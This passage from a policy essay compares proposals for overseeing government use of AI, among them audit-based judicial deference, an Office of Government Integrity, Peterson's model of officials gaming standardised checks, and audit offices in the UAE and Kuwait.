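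The arrangement doesn't help victims who don't know they have been harmed, such as a builder whom an AI has moved down a list for permits. Congress could require the audit office to notify them, though the Supreme Court might see even that as executive work. The ministry could also refuse to send the log, and the audit office would then have to ask a court for it.

Other countries can combine independence with authority more easily. The European Union's data protection authorities have legal guarantees of independence and can order a public body to stop processing personal data. They might not be able to stop an inspection AI, though, because much of the company information it holds is not personal data. Many countries also have information commissions, which hear appeals when an agency refuses to release documents and can often order a remedy. Just Security's *Government Use of AI is Expanding*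 suggests such a commission for government AI in the United States. It also warns that information commissions are often among the first targets when a democracy backslides, so a monitor with real powers would probably be an early target too.

### Deference to audit

Caputo would divide the work between auditors and judges differently. An agency that relies on an AI would have to keep a "Model and System Dossier" describing the system's purpose and training data, how well it performs for different groups, how testers tried to make it fail, every change to it and the officials responsible. If independent auditors verified that the agency met set standards, a court would presume that the technical side of its decisions was reasonable. A challenger could still win by proving a specific flaw.

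One advantage is that judges, who can't assess a model themselves, can check whether somebody competent has. Agencies would also have a reason to pay for good audits, and one audit could cover thousands of decisions. Caputo therefore expects the cost of oversight to grow more slowly than the use of AI, but concedes that if it doesn't, the dossier will only add paperwork.

However, the inspection AI might well pass the audit, because auditors would look for unequal treatment of groups that discrimination law protects, and people in towns with opposition mayors are not such a group. The judge would then presume that the AI was sound, which would put the owner's lawyers at a disadvantage. Their best hope would be the dossier's record of changes.

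Caputo would also require agencies to give notice when an update materially changes an AI's results. In this case, each month's update moves the rate by only half a percentage point. If the threshold for notice were one point, the ministry could double the rate in a year without giving notice. The agency should have to compare each version with both the previous one and the one in use a year earlier.

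The choice of auditor matters even more. Caputo suggests a combination of the agency's own audit unit, the GAO, inspectors general and a central reviewer for high-impact systems, perhaps in the White House budget office. He acknowledges that an agency's own auditors may lack independence, but the same concern applies to the budget office, which the president controls, and to inspectors general, whom the president can dismiss. A captured auditor usually just fails to catch problems, but here its approval would also help the agency win in court. Judges should presume that an AI is sound only if the auditor works outside the executive, had access to the whole log and checked for political patterns.

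### The Office of Government Integrity

Cohen and colleagues propose a new independent agency called the Office of Government Integrity. Existing inspectors general would stay in their departments, but their council, which the budget office now influences, would move into the new agency. The agency would look for government systems or data that could be used to hide unlawful conduct, frustrate oversight, violate civil liberties or concentrate too much power in one part of the executive. Its mandate would be closer to the authoritarian-conduct criteria than that of any existing American body.

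The office could compel documents and testimony, and it could test other agencies' systems for weaknesses by attacking them. Because the office itself could become dangerous, its staff could read the systems they examined but not change them, and deliberately taking data away would be a crime. Permanent logs would record everything they did, and a legislative committee would receive regular reports.

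In the inspection case, the office could find out who had changed the AI's rule and alert Congress and the public, but it couldn't make the ministry change the rule back. Cohen and colleagues deliberately give it no power to command or block other agencies. Their proposals also leave out law enforcement and border control, where a ruler might have the most use for an obedient AI.

They published the plan in May 2026, eight weeks before *Slaughter*. They had considered putting the office in Congress, beside or inside the GAO, but thought Congress might be too weak a check on the executive. The ruling makes Congress look like the better place for it. The office would lose little by moving, since it would have no executive powers. It might have more trouble getting access to departments' computers, because a president could argue that Congress has no right to it.

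### Who decides what counts as abuse

People will disagree about when one part of the executive has "too much" power, and nobody elects the staff who would make that judgment. A monitor with a political agenda could call any policy she disliked authoritarian, and even a careful monitor will be accused of political bias. Republican senator Mike Lee said in 2025 that the GAO had "lost credibility as an independent body", according to Talking Points Memo.

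A legislature can reduce bias by setting the test before anyone sees the data. For example, it could require a ministry to explain any gap of more than 2 percentage points that lasts three months, whichever party benefits. Analysts could see the towns labelled only as A or B, and learn which were the opposition's after writing down their conclusions. They could also run the same test on the previous government's decisions. The monitor would publish the figures, and a judge would decide whether the ministry had broken the law.

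But a precise test is also easier to evade. A minister who knew about the 2-point limit could keep the gap at 1.9 points, which would still mean 380 extra inspections in the opposition towns. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, develops this problem into a mathematical model. One government sets up AI systems and standard checks in good faith, and a later government with worse intentions learns what the checks let through. The probability that the later government finds at least one harmful measure that passes is:

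p = 1 − e^−(m + hxs)

Here x is how widely the state uses AI, s is how standardised the checks are, h is how easily officials can learn from repeated attempts, and m is the exposure that exists without standard checks. If m is 0 and hxs is 0.1, the probability is about 10 per cent. If the state then uses AI five times as widely and makes its checks twice as standardised, hxs rises to 1 and the probability to 63 per cent.

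These numbers are illustrative, and Peterson has no data on real governments. For the model, Peterson also assumes that standard checks leave plenty of doubtful cases to exploit. Peterson acknowledges that clearer rules might remove most of the doubt, which would reduce the danger. The danger comes from letting officials keep trying until something passes. Peterson doesn't recommend keeping worse records, since good records help outsiders catch open violations.

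Peterson proposes limiting those attempts, keeping the reviewers separate from the people who put the AI to work, and reversing abuses quickly. A ministry should therefore not have its own copy of the audit office's AI monitor, because it could adjust the inspection rule until the monitor stopped flagging the rule. The audit office can publish its criteria but vary the exact comparisons, for example by sorting towns by the mayor's party in one quarter and by the result of the last national election in the next.

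### An audit office for the United Arab Emirates

All of these plans rely on judges, legislators or voters whom the government does not control. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a harder test, because hereditary rulers govern it and political parties are illegal. *The Future of AI in the GCC Post-NPM Landscape* (Albous, Alboloushi and Lacheret, 2025), which compares the UAE with Kuwait, recommends that the UAE set up an independent Algorithmic Accountability and Audit Office by statute. It would control its own budget and publish a yearly report to the Federal National Council.

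They also recommend a public register of the government's high-risk systems, yearly outside audits, and a right to an explanation and a remedy for people seriously affected by an automated decision, with authority to compel the agency to put things right. Most of the bodies in the table lack that authority.

The office could do a lot of good when an AI makes a mistake, such as wrongly refusing a shopkeeper's licence, because the rulers would have little reason to defend the error. The Emirates' equivalent of the inspection case might be an AI that burdens the companies of a family that has fallen out with a ruler. The office would report this to a council that can only advise. Rulers appoint half of the council's 40 members and choose who may vote for the rest.

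Albous and colleagues describe a single chain of command for AI. An official told them that ministries ask "by when", not "why", when they are told to connect their systems. An audit office at the end of that chain could also give the rulers another way to watch their officials.

They suggest funding oversight with 5 to 10 per cent of the money that automation saves. One programme in Dubai reports savings of 725 million dirhams, which would yield 36 to 73 million dirhams ($10 million to $20 million). Funding the office this way would spare it an annual argument over its budget, but it would earn more whenever an agency reported larger savings, including savings from refusing people too readily. A fixed charge on what agencies spend on AI would avoid that problem.

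The office would not restrain a ruler who wanted to abuse an AI. But it would leave behind registers, logs and trained auditors that would be useful if the country's politics changed.

### Kuwait and the danger of paralysis

Kuwait illustrates the opposite problem. According to Albous and colleagues, the cabinet, two technology agencies and parliament can each delay an AI project. One official described getting a dataset approved as "three signatures, three calendars". Google Cloud signed an agreement with Kuwait in January 2023, but more than two years later Kuwait had not approved a licence for a data centre. Meanwhile, the UAE went from trials to hundreds of working services.

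The comparison has limits. Kuwait's AI funding also lapses at the end of the year under its budget rules, which would slow projects down even with a single approver. And the emir suspended parliament in May 2024, before the researchers began their interviews, so parliament's part in the delays must largely date from before then. Still, several vetoes plausibly do more harm than one. If six monitors could each halt an AI, and each wrongly halted 5 per cent of systems a year, independently of the others, about a quarter of all systems would be halted needlessly each year.

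Kuwait's officials needed approval before they could act. The six monitors described here would mostly read records afterwards, so they need not delay anything. The ministry would send them all the same log in the same format, and only a judge could make the ministry stop using the AI.

Interviews and requests for documents would still take up officials' time, especially if six monitors asked the same questions. The monitors could agree on a lead for each inquiry, who would collect the others' questions and share the answers. The others should keep the right to ask officials directly, in case the government has captured the lead monitor.
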